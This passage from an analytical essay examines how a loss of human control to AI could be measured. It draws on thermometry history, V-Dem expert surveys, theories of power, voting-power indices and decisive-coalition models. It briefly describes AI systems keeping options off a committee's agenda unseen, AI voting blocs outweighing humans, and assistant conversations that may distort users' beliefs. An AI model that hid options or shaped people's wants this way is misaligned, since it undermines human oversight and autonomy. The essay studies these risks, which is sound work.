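All four averages rise when the temperatures are in kelvin, the scale that starts at absolute zero, so the contradiction disappears. Essex and colleagues justify the fourth-power mean by the law of thermal radiation, but that law holds only for temperatures in kelvin.

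Their evidence from real weather stations is harder to dismiss. For twelve stations between 1979 and 2000, the simple mean rose by 0.06 °C per decade, but most of the other averages they tried fell. One family of averages uses exponentials to give more weight to hot or cold places, and its trend is the same in either unit. With moderate extra weight on cold places, this average fell by 0.04 °C per decade. So when some places warm and others cool, the weights can determine whether the average rises or falls. That is mathematically correct, although twelve stations over two decades are weak evidence about the whole planet, and the paper does not claim otherwise.

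On RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, rasmus (2007) replied in a post also titled *Does a Global Temperature Exist?*. He argues that carbon dioxide affects surface temperatures everywhere, while much natural variation warms one region and cools another. A simple mean therefore makes the change shared by the stations stand out, because the regional variations partly cancel. On this view the average needs no physical justification, because its purpose is to make a test more sensitive, and sea level could be used instead. He also points out that a single thermometer reading represents the average over some volume of air, so the objection would rule out regional temperatures as well.

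Another common defence of the average temperature is that it tracks heat content and impacts, but it does so imperfectly. According to Forster and colleagues, only about 1 per cent of the excess heat between 1971 and 2018 went into the atmosphere, and surface temperature can become decoupled from the energy imbalance over a decade or so as the ocean moves heat around. They therefore consider total heat a more robust indicator of the rate of change. Heat is also measured in joules, which can be added, so the objection about intensive quantities does not apply to it. Essex and colleagues wrote in 2006 that nobody knew the trend in the planet's total energy, but scientists now publish it every year with an uncertainty range.

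A good index need not be a cause. Essex and colleagues are right that a glacier melts because of the temperature where it stands, and that the global mean causes nothing locally. But days of marine heatwave have more than tripled since 1991, while the global mean rose. Forster and colleagues also report that forcing and surface temperature together largely explain how the energy imbalance has varied. The global mean, although a constructed average, therefore works in a physical law, as the definition of a state variable requires. The objection would be much stronger against an index of human control, since researchers know of no underlying quantity that it would reflect in the way the global mean reflects heat.

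### How thermometers came to measure temperature

Temperature itself once lacked a unit and agreed instruments. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that every workman marked thermometers by his own standard, according to NYU lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature*, a book by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang. People proposed at least 35 temperature scales between 1641 and 1780, according to The Irish Times' *Weighing the scales from freezing to boiling*.

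Fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling of water, solved only part of the problem, because thermometers that agree at those points can disagree between them. If makers mark 0 and 100 at those points on mercury, alcohol and water thermometers and divide the distance evenly, then when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. At most one of them can be right. Scientists would need to know how each liquid expands with temperature to tell which, but they would need a correct thermometer to learn that. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement: a scientist infers a hidden quantity X from a visible quantity Y using a law, but cannot test the law without values of X.

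In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to get round it by mixing known amounts of hot and cold water and calculating what the temperature ought to be. On his scale water boiled at 80. For a mixture that should have been at 40, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he chose mercury. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. John Dalton's theory put the true temperatures of the mixtures higher than De Luc's calculation did, and René-Just Haüy's put them lower. Both theories treated heat as a fluid called caloric, which does not exist.

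In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault made progress by setting a weaker requirement, that thermometers of the same type must at least agree with each other. This is called comparability in the NYU notes. Mercury thermometers failed the test, since one in crystal glass showed 360.5 °C and one in ordinary glass showed 354 °C when an air thermometer showed 350 °C. Air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) treats this agreement as the minimum for a measurable quantity, since one situation cannot have several temperatures merely because the instruments differ.

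Regnault had not shown that air thermometers were correct. His apparatus even contained a mercury thermometer, which measured the temperature of the small amount of air in the connecting tubes, where its errors hardly mattered. Thermodynamics later defined temperature without reference to any particular substance, which allowed physicists to correct the gas thermometer, even though they had built the theory partly on measurements made with it. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration, in which scientists adopt a standard they cannot yet justify and use what they learn from it to improve it.

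### Immature or unmeasurable?

This history weakens the argument that human control cannot be measured because nobody can measure it now. Regnault's results came two centuries after the earliest of those 35 scales, while the main paper on gradual disempowerment dates from January 2025. *The Problem of Coordination and the Pursuit of Structural Constraints in Psychology* makes a similar point about psychology, attributing the field's slow progress partly to a failure to face the problem that thermometry had to solve.

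But looking only at successful concepts is misleading. The study of heat produced both temperature and caloric, which was later abandoned, and an eighteenth-century physicist could have defended research on either by saying that the science was young. This defense is useful only if its supporters can say what would count against it.

Regnault's test is the easiest place to start. Two teams could independently apply the same written procedure to the same ministry. If their scores differed widely, the procedure would not yet measure anything. The next question would be whether further work reduces the disagreement. Mercury thermometers disagreed because different kinds of glass expand differently, a physical fault that makers could study. If teams measuring human control found comparable faults and their results converged as they fixed them, the subject would look merely immature. But if they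 shared all their data, corrected every error and still disagreed because only some of them counted shopping as influence, more work of the same kind would not help, since they would be disagreeing about values.

Teams can agree because they made the same mistake, so a measure should also predict something its makers did not use to build it, such as whether a government withdraws an automated system after the public turns against it.

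A third possible outcome is that several procedures each pass Regnault's test but give different numbers. Comparability can't be used to choose between them. They might be measuring different things, as people discovered when they separated heat from temperature. Melting ice, for example, absorbs heat without getting warmer. So if researchers repeatedly fail to find a single number for human control, that could mean the phrase covers several measurable quantities.

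### Measuring democracy by asking experts

Political scientists already publish numbers for things that no instrument can detect. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, rates democratic institutions around the world. V-Dem explains that anyone can look up whether a legislature has the right to investigate the executive, but judging how far it does so in practice takes someone who knows the country. The project draws on more than 4,200 experts, typically five for each country and year.

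One question is whether people are free from political killings. An answer of 0 means the state kills opponents systematically, usually with its leaders' approval, and 4 means it does not kill them at all. Governments hide such killings, and experts may use different sources. Experts may also interpret the wording differently, so one may choose "somewhat respected" and another "mostly respected" for the same situation.

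Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, describe how the project deals with this. They assume that each country has a latent value z, a position on a continuous scale that nobody observes directly. Each expert perceives z with some error and then picks a category according to personal cut-off points. The probability that an expert chooses category k is

P(k) = F((τₖ − z)/σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − z)/σ)

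where τₖ₋₁ and τₖ are the expert's lower and upper cut-offs for that category, σ is the typical size of the expert's errors, and F is usually the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose z is 1.0, and an expert uses category 3 for anything between 0.5 and 1.5. With a typical error of 0.5, the expert will answer 3 about 68 per cent of the time. With a typical error of 2, the figure drops to 20 per cent, and the answers are mostly noise. A stricter colleague who starts category 3 at 1.2 will usually give a lower rating to the same situation. A plain average of the ratings would treat all of these people alike.

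The computer estimates the latent values, cut-offs and errors together, and gives more weight to experts with higher estimated reliability. Putting strict and lenient experts on a common scale requires cases that link them, so some experts rate several countries, and some rate descriptions of imaginary ones. Each country and year gets a value, usually between −5 and 5, and a range that holds 68 per cent of the probability. V-Dem treats two values as different only if their ranges do not overlap.

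The model's weakness is that it measures reliability by comparing experts with one another. If all five rate a country 0.3 too low for the same reason, they will agree, the model will treat their ratings as reliable, and the published range will be no wider than before. V-Dem acknowledges that judgements may vary systematically across groups of experts. For trends, the most important dispute is about errors that change over time, on which V-Dem refers readers to a 2024 analysis by Tetteh and Edgell. If experts everywhere became more pessimistic about democracy, the scores would fall even if no institution had changed. Asking experts to rate the same imaginary country again years later would reveal a shift in their standards, but not that alarming news coverage had distorted their picture of a real country.

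Slow changes are also hard to measure with expert surveys. Pemstein and colleagues say that experts tend to judge whole periods rather than single years, and V-Dem's software lets them drag one rating across many years. An expert who treats two decades as a single period may miss a gradual loss, or record it as a sudden drop when the next period begins. An expert survey meant to detect a gradual loss of human control would run the same risk.

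Applying V-Dem's method to human control would still give researchers a common scale for different countries and years, a stated uncertainty, and a way to tell whether raters agree, all of which they now lack. They could then search for laws that connect the scores to causes and effects, but the method does not supply those laws. Its measurement equations make no assumption about how one year's value leads to the next. Pemstein and colleagues tried assuming that each year resembles the year before, but dropped the assumption after Germany's high post-war scores pulled up the estimates for the years of the Holocaust.

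A survey of this kind can never have some properties of a physical measurement. The statistical model defines its unit, which, unlike the joule, doesn't correspond to a physical amount. Five experts who read the same reports don't provide five independent measurements. However well the model corrects for disagreement, its inputs are opinions, so its values will always depend on opinion.

### Construct validity

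The construct validity of such scores is the degree to which they capture the concepts they are named after. For example, the overrides that Boudreaux proposes to count might become rarer because the staff have stopped checking, which would be a loss of control, or because the software has improved and now recommends what the staff would have chosen. The count is the same in both cases, so it cannot be a valid measure of control without other information.

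*Validity and Truth* (Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, 2017) defines a test as valid for an attribute if its scores measure that attribute. They argue that the meaning of "measure" depends on the theory of measurement one adopts. The philosopher Larroulet Philippi objects to any definition that leaves out what the measurement is for, because different purposes require different properties. For example, a rough yearly rating of human control might be good enough to warn a parliament of a decline but useless for working out how much of the decline AI had caused.

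Researchers test validity by checking whether a measure behaves as theory predicts. *Constructs vs. Variables* explains that scientists accept a construct, an attribute they cannot see, when a network of theoretical relations links it to consequences they can check. One such relation might be that when human control is high, policy changes after public opinion does. The test is only as reliable as the theory behind it, and the theory of human control is still mostly verbal.

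It also matters whether the concept causes the indicators or the indicators define the concept. A rise in temperature makes both mercury and alcohol expand, so the two thermometers' readings should rise and fall together, and discarding one loses some precision but doesn't change what "temperature" means. The Human Development Index, however, defines development by life expectancy, schooling and income. These need not move together, and dropping schooling would change the concept. V-Dem's model assumes that a country's real condition causes the experts' ratings. If researchers applied it to indicators that define a concept, it would treat real differences between them as measurement error.

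Wages as a share of income, the responsiveness of governments and the human share of cultural production might all be symptoms of one underlying condition, or "human control" might just be a name for the three together. Nobody has shown which is right. Finding that all three fall at the same time would not settle it, because losses in one system could cause losses in the others even without a shared underlying condition.

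## Control, influence, power and agency: what would be measured

Researchers who want to measure human control first have to say whether they mean influence, power, control or agency. Influence is the difference that people's wishes or actions actually make to an outcome. Power is the capacity to bring about a range of outcomes, whether or not anyone uses it. Control is the ability to steer a system towards a chosen outcome and to correct it when it goes off course. Agency is the capacity to form one's own goals and act on them.

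Someone can have control, influence, power or agency without having all four. A shareholder who has 51 per cent of the votes but never uses them, and whom the directors never think about, has power over the company but no influence on it. A protester whose letter reaches a wavering minister influences one decision but may have no power to do it again. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical AI that gives someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. She could bring about almost anything but couldn't choose what, so she has power without control. A prisoner who decides for herself how to spend the day has agency but little power, while a president who adopts whatever goals his advisers suggest has power but little agency.

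Scholars don't use "control", "influence", "power" and "agency" consistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* describes a deep disagreement over whether power means getting other people to do what one wants ("power over") or being able to act ("power to"). Comparing the quantities that authors define is therefore safer than comparing the names they give them.

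### Influence as a difference between probabilities

The best-known formula comes from the American political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957). He uses power, influence and control interchangeably, but his formula measures what this section calls influence. For a person or group A, another person or group B, and a response x, it is

M = P(B does x if A acts) − P(B does x if A does not act)

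Suppose a parliament will restrict an automated policing system with a probability of 0.6 if citizens petition for it, and 0.5 if they don't. Then M is 0.1, and across 100 such cases petitions would raise the expected number of restrictions from 50 to 60. If both probabilities were 0.95, the citizens would nearly always get the restriction, but M would be zero. Dahl's own example is a man on a street corner who "commands" all drivers to keep to the right, which they would have done without him.

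M ranges from −1 to 1. Dahl supposes that a student has a 1 per cent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, which rises to 99 per cent when his teacher threatens to fail him, so the teacher's M is 0.98. If a son would have stayed at home but always goes swimming when his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn, the father's M is −1.

Each value of M applies to one action and one response, and there is no general way to combine the values. Dahl compares a professor who can make ten students attend a Friday exam with a police department that can stop half the illegal parking near his office. He concludes that nobody can say which has more power without deciding how the two achievements compare. Likewise, "human influence over society" has no value of M until someone decides how much each outcome counts.

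The formula also requires data on what happens when A does nothing, which are often missing. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. They had no record of what each senator had done before a vote, so they treated his own vote as a sign of which side he had worked for. A senator who did no work but always guessed which side would win and voted with it, whom Dahl calls a chameleon, would have come top. Records of what senators did before votes would reveal the chameleons, but Dahl doubted that many such records existed for the Senate and suggested that other institutions were unlikely to have better ones.

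Even complete records might mislead. If citizens petition mainly when they expect to win, restrictions will be more common after petitions than without them, and M will be positive even if no politician reads a petition. Dahl deliberately left aside the question of whether power is a kind of cause, but finding out what difference people make requires answering it.

### Capacity and its use

A record of what people did also leaves out what they could have done. In *Power* (1974, expanded in 2005), the sociologist Steven Lukes describes two ways of mistaking something else for power. The "exercise fallacy" is equating power with its use, for example by counting who wins votes. The "vehicle fallacy" is equating it with resources such as money or weapons. The United States had far more weapons than its opponents in Vietnam and still could not get the outcome it wanted.

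The political theorist Peter Morriss, on whom Lukes draws, treats power as a capacity. He distinguishes ability, which people keep even when circumstances prevent them from using it, from "ableness", which they have only when circumstances allow them to use that ability. A judge who knows how to spot a faulty risk score has the ability to reject it, but she may lack the ableness if the court gives her two minutes per case.

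Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, disputes the vehicle fallacy, arguing that counting resources is legitimate if they are measured relative to what others have, because the power of money depends on its distribution. For example, if household incomes rose while households' share of total spending fell, looking only at incomes would make a relative loss of power look like a gain.

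Capacity is hard to measure because much of it stays unused. Lukes concedes that claims about an unexercised power depend on guesses about what would happen if some conditions changed and others did not. He also reports the complaint that citing a capacity explains nothing, as when the doctor in Molière's play says that opium makes people sleep because of its "dormitive power". That complaint has less force when the aim is to warn rather than to explain. A parliament would want to know that it could no longer shut down a system, even if nobody could yet explain why.

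### Powerful or lucky

The British political philosopher Brian Barry asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. He defined luck as the probability that someone gets the outcome they want without doing anything, and decisiveness as how much that probability rises if they make an effort (quoted in Lukes and Haglund, 2005, *Power and Luck*). In the petition example, the citizens' luck is 0.5 and their decisiveness is 0.1, the same value as Dahl's M.

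Barry's definition of power goes further than M. An actor has more power the more opposition it could overcome, so measuring power requires asking what would happen if other people wanted something else. Suppose two towns each get the public services they want 95 per cent of the time without trying. The government then turns against both, and the figure falls to 10 per cent. Campaigning raises it to 70 per cent in the first town but makes no difference in the second. The towns were equally lucky before the government turned against them, but only the first was powerful, and data on services alone from that earlier period could not have shown the difference.

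Dowding extended the idea to "systematic luck", meaning that some people, because of their place in society, regularly get what they want without acting. His example is business owners in a democracy, whose interests politicians protect because voters punish a weak economy. He accepts that such owners may also be powerful. To distinguish power from luck alone, he asks whether people can respond when someone challenges their interests.

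Lukes and Haglund object that calling a lasting match between interests and outcomes "luck" does not explain why the match lasts. Business owners constrain politicians by deciding where to invest, even without trying to influence anyone. Income is distributed differently in Scandinavia than in other capitalist countries, and Lukes and Haglund take this as evidence that political choices, not fate, determine how much power owners have. Dowding replies that systematic luck can be explained by analysing how far different people's preferences agree.

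This dispute affects how one describes gradual disempowerment. On Barry's definitions, much of what Kulveit and colleagues call implicit control is luck, because citizens benefit from being needed without doing anything to bring this about. For Lukes and Haglund it could be power, since they do not think power requires deliberate action. If a state began to fund itself by taxing AI profits, people who agreed on every consequence could still disagree about whether citizens had lost power or had stopped being lucky.

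### Power over what people want

All the measures so far take people's wishes as given. Lukes argues that this misses the most effective kind of power. He distinguishes three views of power. On the first, which he attributes to Dahl and his followers, the powerful are those who win open disputes. The second adds control of the agenda, which lets some people keep others' grievances from coming to a decision. The third adds the shaping of wants, so that people accept their place because they think it natural or can't imagine an alternative. On this third view, an absence of complaints can be a result of power, so it doesn't necessarily show agreement.

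Lukes and Haglund cite John Gaventa's study of mining communities in Appalachia, where all three forms of power appeared over time. The mine owners first won open conflicts, then controlled which issues came up, and eventually could count on the miners' acquiescence. Someone who surveyed the miners' satisfaction only at the end could have mistaken their acquiescence for contentment.

Suppose a town council puts face-recognition cameras on every street, and 30 of 100 residents approve. Over the next few years, AI-written local news persuades 50 of the opponents, so approval rises to 80 per cent without any change in policy. Those 50 residents might instead have changed their minds because the cameras cut crime. A measure based on satisfied preferences would rise from 30 to 80 in both cases, and also if the council had changed its policy to suit 50 more people. The measure therefore cannot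 distinguish a government that follows its citizens' wishes from one that shapes them.

There is some evidence of this problem in individual conversations. *Who's in Charge?* found that users of Claude, an AI assistant, gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. The ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and the study mostly measured the potential for distortion rather than actual distortion. Still, anyone who used approval as a sign of empowerment would have scored those conversations too high.

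Lukes's view needs a way to identify people's real interests, by which he means what they would want if nobody had shaped their wants. A ruler could abuse this idea by claiming to know his subjects' interests better than they do. Lukes answers that people must identify their own interests, choosing with relative autonomy and independently of the power in question, for example through democratic participation. This safeguard is reasonable where such independence exists, but if AI systems produced most of a society's news, entertainment and conversation, researchers might find no group independent enough to ask.

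*Steven Lukes on the concept of power* (Morriss, 2006) criticises Lukes on different grounds. Lukes originally held that A exercises power over B by affecting B contrary to B's interests, but had since admitted that this definition was flawed. Morriss argues that the admission undermines the original argument, and that Lukes could rescue it only by recognising that he was not using a concept of power at all. If Morriss is right, the shaping of wants still needs to be measured, but as something other than power, which in the terms used here is mainly a loss of agency.

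### The kindly master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit imagines a slave whose kind master never interferes and grants every wish. Pettit says the slave is still dominated, because the master could interfere at any time and nothing would stop him. The slave's wants may be entirely his own, so Lukes's third view need not apply, and he would get a perfect score on a survey of satisfied wishes. But he lacks protection that does not depend on the master's mood. Detecting this domination would require checking whether laws, courts or votes could stop the master, because a record of good treatment does not show whether such protection exists.

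If any capacity to interfere with people counts as dominating them, the idea could apply to almost everyone. A surgeon could harm an unconscious patient, and most neighbours could break a window. Lukes similarly warns that treating all control that people resist as a violation of their autonomy would turn nearly all influence into power over someone. Pettit answers that a capacity to interfere dominates people only if they have no effective check on it, and patients can sue surgeons. This makes the idea usable, but researchers must still judge how well each check works. For example, a court that takes ten years to decide a case may provide almost no check.

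Domination also requires a dominant person or group, which gradual disempowerment might not have. Morriss distinguishes impotence, which is lacking power, from domination, which is being subject to someone else's power. People can be powerless because of how their society works, even if nobody planned or wanted that. Lukes gives the example of city housing, which can become unaffordable through the uncoordinated choices of buyers, lenders, developers and planners. He adds that politicians are powerful, and responsible, if they could remedy this but don't. A measure of domination alone would miss any loss of influence for which no dominant person or group could be found.

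### Three cases

A count of how much work AI does would put a programmer who delegates all her code to an AI and reviews the results in the same category as an official who approves every recommendation an AI makes. It might entirely miss a citizen who is well served by institutions that no longer need citizens.

The programmer decides what the software is for and can stop any of it from shipping, so her influence is high. She can probably produce more kinds of software than before, so her power may have grown. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* also argues that people who use AI to write all their code are not necessarily disempowered in any important sense. But she may forget how to write code. *Who's in Charge?* compares such losses to no longer navigating by the stars after getting GPS, and counts them as disempowering only if people need the lost skill to see the world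 accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values. Reviewing code well seems to require some skill in writing it. If she loses so much of that skill that she can no longer find faults, she will still choose the goal but will have lost half of control, the ability to correct the system.

The official is harder to judge, because his approval rate is ambiguous in the same way as Boudreaux's count of overrides. If he would approve anything, M is zero. But the AI may have learned what he rejects and stopped recommending it, in which case he has a great deal of influence even though he never says no. Dahl's chameleon is the opposite case, a senator who seemed to lead the majority but was only adapting to it.

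*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests testing this by sending the official recommendations that he ought to reject. If a tester mixes 100 faulty recommendations into his normal work and he stops 95, he is a real check on the system, however rarely he uses that ability, but if he stops only 3, he is a rubber stamp. A commenter on the post points out that human oversight can also fail after someone has noticed an error, because the institution fears liability or responds too slowly. The test would therefore measure the official's ability to catch mistakes better than the ministry's ability to correct them. It would also reveal little about his agency, since he might have his own view of each case or simply adopt the machine's.

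The citizen gets good schools, hospitals and courts whatever she does. Dahl's two probabilities are equally high, so her influence is zero. Barry would call her lucky, and would say she has power only if she could still get these services when the institutions opposed her. Pettit would call her dominated if some person or group could withdraw the services at will. She may still have as much agency as ever in her private life, where she chooses her work, friends and beliefs, unless the institutions have also shaped what she wants.

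| Case | Influence | Power | Control | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer who reviews AI code | High | Kept, perhaps greater | Kept while she can find and fix faults | Kept |
| Official who approves everything | None, unless the AI has adapted to him | Kept on paper | Lost if he misses planted errors | Unclear |
| Well-served citizen | None | Lost, unless she could resist a hostile turn | Lost | Kept, unless others shape her wants |

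### Individual, collective and distributional loss

These verdicts concern single people, and adding them up does not give a verdict on humanity. Suppose five people decide a rule by majority vote and all of them vote yes. No one of them could have changed the result by voting no, so each person's M is zero. Together they decided the result, so their joint M is one. The individual values add up to zero, which would suggest that nobody had any influence.

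A collective loss occurs when people can no longer act together to change an outcome, whatever each can do alone. Lukes says that groups such as states, associations and movements can have power if they can coordinate their members. The hammer manufacturer in the CBS News example still has full authority over his factory, but he and his rivals together do not control where their industry is going. They might all prefer to keep their staff, but if they can't agree to do so, any owner who refuses to automate will go out of business.

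A distributional loss occurs when some people lose power to others. Who Rules America's *Studying Power* calls power over other people distributive power, and uses Max Weber's definition of power as the chance to realise one's will even against resistance. Suppose ten directors decide what every AI system in a country of fifty million people does, and can correct any system that departs from their instructions. Humans then have complete control of AI, but nearly everyone in the country has lost control to the ten directors.

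Whether an index detects this depends on whose capacity it measures. The sociologist Talcott Parsons defined power as a society's capacity to reach shared goals, which can grow for everyone at once, as credit does in an economy. Lukes objects that this definition hides conflicts in which some people overrule others. An index based on Parsons's definition could rise while the ten directors took over, because the country as a whole would be getting more done. An index based on Weber's definition would show the concentration, but if all fifty million people lost influence at the same rate, it might miss the loss because their relative positions would stay the same.

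The programmer's fading skill could be a loss only to her if her colleagues can still find the faults. If every programmer loses the same skill, society loses a capacity that employers can't restore by hiring. A study of individuals would have to measure both how many people had lost an ability and whether enough people still had it.

### Facts and concepts

More data could settle many of the disagreements about the three cases. Researchers can find out how many planted errors the official stops, whether the programmer can still repair the code, and whether the citizen's representatives have ever forced an institution to change course. They can compare the AI's early recommendations with its later ones for evidence that it adapted to the official. Whether ten directors can correct their systems is also a factual question, although the answer may stay uncertain until they try.

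Other disagreements would remain even with a complete record. Two people could agree that the citizen's M is zero, that nobody has manipulated her, and that she will probably be well treated for life. One might say that she has lost nothing that matters, and the other, following Pettit, that she has lost her freedom. Lukes argues that power is an "essentially contested" concept, so reasonable people with different moral and political views can agree about the facts and still disagree about where power lies. They could also disagree about how much each outcome should count, and about whether humanity has kept control if ten people have all of it.

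The boundary between the two can move. Lukes insists that evidence can support or refute the hypotheses behind claims about people's real interests. If residents who had never seen the AI-written news still opposed the cameras, that would be evidence that the news had changed the others' minds. It would not show that the change was bad for them, since the news might have been accurate.

Dahl ends his paper with an imaginary dialogue about a similar problem. One speaker wants to drop the word "power" and label each measurable version separately, as "Power 1", "Power 2" and so on. The other wants to keep the general concept as a standard, so that researchers can see what each practical measure leaves out. For human control, separate labels have an advantage, because people who disagree about what is worth protecting could still check how many planted errors an official caught. But they would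 need the general concept to decide whether a fall in that number showed a loss of control or only that one official was paying less attention.

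## Formal indices of human power

Researchers have turned several of these concepts into formulas. Some give the chance that one member of a group decides a vote, and others count the outcomes a person can bring about. These formulas produce exact numbers for a committee or a simulated world. To apply them to a whole society, researchers would need a list of the actions people can take, the outcomes that could follow, and a model that links the two.

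### Voting power

The Penrose–Banzhaf index is a voter's chance of being pivotal, meaning that the result would change if that voter alone switched sides. Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist, published the idea in 1946, and John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, reached it independently in 1965. The calculation uses the number of votes each voter has and the quota, the number of yes votes a proposal needs. It treats each voter's choice as an independent coin toss. On that assumption, the index equals Dahl's M, the difference the voter's choice makes to the chance that a proposal passes.

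Suppose five humans decide by simple majority. Each person is pivotal when exactly two of the other four vote yes. Those four can vote in 16 ways, and 6 of these contain exactly two yes votes, so each person's index is 6/16, or 0.375.

The organisation then adds four AI systems as full members and sets the quota at five of nine. Now a human is pivotal when exactly four of the other eight vote yes, which happens in 70 of 256 cases. Each human's index falls to 0.273, but it would have fallen just as far if the four new members had been people.

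If the four AIs are copies of one model and always vote alike, the humans lose much more power. A human is pivotal only if the AIs vote yes and all the other humans vote no, or the other way round. The AI bloc is pivotal unless all five humans agree.

| Committee | Each human | AI members | Human share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans | 0.375 | None | 100% |
| Five humans, four AIs voting independently | 0.273 | 0.273 each | 56% |
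| Five humans, four AIs voting as one bloc | 0.0625 | 0.9375 for the bloc | 56% |

Counting seats would show no difference between the last two committees. The humans still have a majority, so if they agreed to always vote together, they would win every vote and the AIs' index would be zero. The result therefore depends on who votes with whom, which a committee's rules do not state.

Treating votes as coin tosses is reasonable for judging a constitution before anyone knows what issues will come up. It works less well for a committee whose members share sources of advice. Suppose the original five humans have no AI colleagues, but three of them always follow the same AI's recommendation. That AI determines every result, but the index, calculated from the voting rules alone, is still 0.375 for each human. An analyst could look for such blocs in past votes, but people who vote alike may have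 reached the same view independently.

Anyone can calculate the index for a body with written voting rules, and political scientists have done so for the Council of the European Union and the US Electoral College. But most of the changes that worry Kulveit and colleagues, such as a firm replacing its call centre staff with software, happen without a vote.

### Power without a vote

A person who chooses the proposals but cannot vote on them has a voting-power index of zero, yet she can have a great deal of power. Suppose an official proposes how to divide 100 million pounds between three districts and a project of her own. Each district has one vote, the official has none, and a proposal needs two votes to pass.

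| | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | Official's project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting budget | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| First proposal | 31 | 31 | 0 | 38 |
| Second proposal | 0 | 32 | 1 | 67 |
| Third proposal | 1 | 0 | 2 | 97 |

Each proposal gives two districts a little more, so all three pass if the districts look only at the next budget. The official ends up with 97 million.

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that foresight alone does not protect the districts, although it might seem to give them a reason to reject the first proposal. In the paper's model, the agenda setter has no vote and chooses her proposals as the process unfolds, and everyone knows everyone else's preferences. She gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting policy, if the preferences meet a condition that holds for problems such as dividing money.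 This is a theorem about that model, and an agenda setter who had to guess what the voters wanted might do worse.

An AI that drafts a committee's options could have this kind of power without holding a seat. It could also leave options out, which is the version that concerns Boudreaux in RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* He calls it practically invisible because people would not know about the options they never saw.

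### RAND's model of decisive coalitions

Moon and Boudreaux build their model on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, which Bossert and Suzumura (2009) define in *Decisive coalitions and coherence properties* as a set of people whose shared preference between any two options becomes the group's preference, whatever the other members want. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive.

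Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. In the committee of five humans, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all entirely human.

When four independent AIs join and the quota is five, there are 126 minimal coalitions of five members each. Only one consists entirely of humans, and humans are a minority in 45. None consists entirely of AIs, because the AIs are one vote short.

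If the AIs vote as a bloc, only six minimal coalitions remain. One contains all five humans, and each of the other five contains the bloc and one human. The humans can therefore act without the AIs only if they are unanimous, while the AIs need only one human to join them. The list of coalitions is more informative than the index of 0.0625 because it also shows what the humans would have to do to win.

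Suppose the organisation then replaces one human with a fifth AI that joins the bloc. The bloc now has five of nine votes and can pass anything alone, while the four humans can pass nothing even if they all agree. The bloc is the only minimal coalition left, and it is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux call this the formal end state of agency erosion. Replacing one person reduced the human share of seats only from 56 to 44 per cent, but it took away the humans' remaining ability to win a vote. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend tracking who belongs to decisive coalitions over time, so that an organisation can see how close it is to this point.

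They describe two ways of changing a committee's membership. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions, and in AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power of their own. Replacing a human member with an AI does both. Agenda control, their third mechanism, leaves the membership unchanged.

The metrics detect agenda control only if the analyst includes the options that were kept off the agenda. Suppose five officials could choose by majority vote among policies A, B and C, but an AI shows them only A and B. Any three officials can still choose between A and B, but they cannot get C even if they prefer it, so no group of officials is decisive over all three policies. An analyst who listed only A and B would conclude that the officials' power had not changed.

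*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats a deployed AI system as the voting rule instead of as a voter, modeling it as a function that takes people's preferences and returns a collective decision. Researchers can then judge the system by the criteria that social choice theory already applies to voting rules. One standard criterion is anonymity, which requires the decision to stay the same if two people swap preferences. This approach tests whether a system meets each criterion rather than measuring how much control people have, so it would help more in designing a system than in tracking a decline in human control.

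### Arrow's theorem and the end state

The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that some groups are in a similar end state from the beginning, without any AI. His theorem applies to a finite group that ranks at least three options. It assumes four things about the group's decision rule:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a complete and consistent ranking, so that if the group prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.
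- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how its members rank those two.

Every rule that meets these conditions has a dictator, a person whose strict preferences the group always follows.

Bossert and Suzumura explain how the theorem follows from the structure of decisive coalitions. The whole group is decisive, because it adopts any preference that everyone shares. Under Arrow's conditions, if a decisive coalition splits into two parts, one of them must be decisive. So one can divide five people into three and two, keep whichever part is decisive, and divide it again. Eventually one person is left, who is the dictator.

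Real committees avoid this result by breaking one of the conditions. Suppose three officials rank the policies A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle rather than a consistent ranking, but no official is a dictator. The metrics of Moon and Boudreaux are useful for rules like this one, where many coalitions can win and their number and membership can change.

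In a committee of five humans that requires unanimity, the only decisive coalition is the whole committee, so this group too has a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. More generally, Bossert and Suzumura report that if only a group's strict preferences have to be consistent, the overlap of any two decisive coalitions is also decisive. A finite group therefore has one smallest decisive coalition contained in all the others. Most people would not say that five humans who can each block a proposal have lost their agency. One therefore cannot tell from the number of minimal coalitions how close a group is to losing human control without also knowing who belongs to them.

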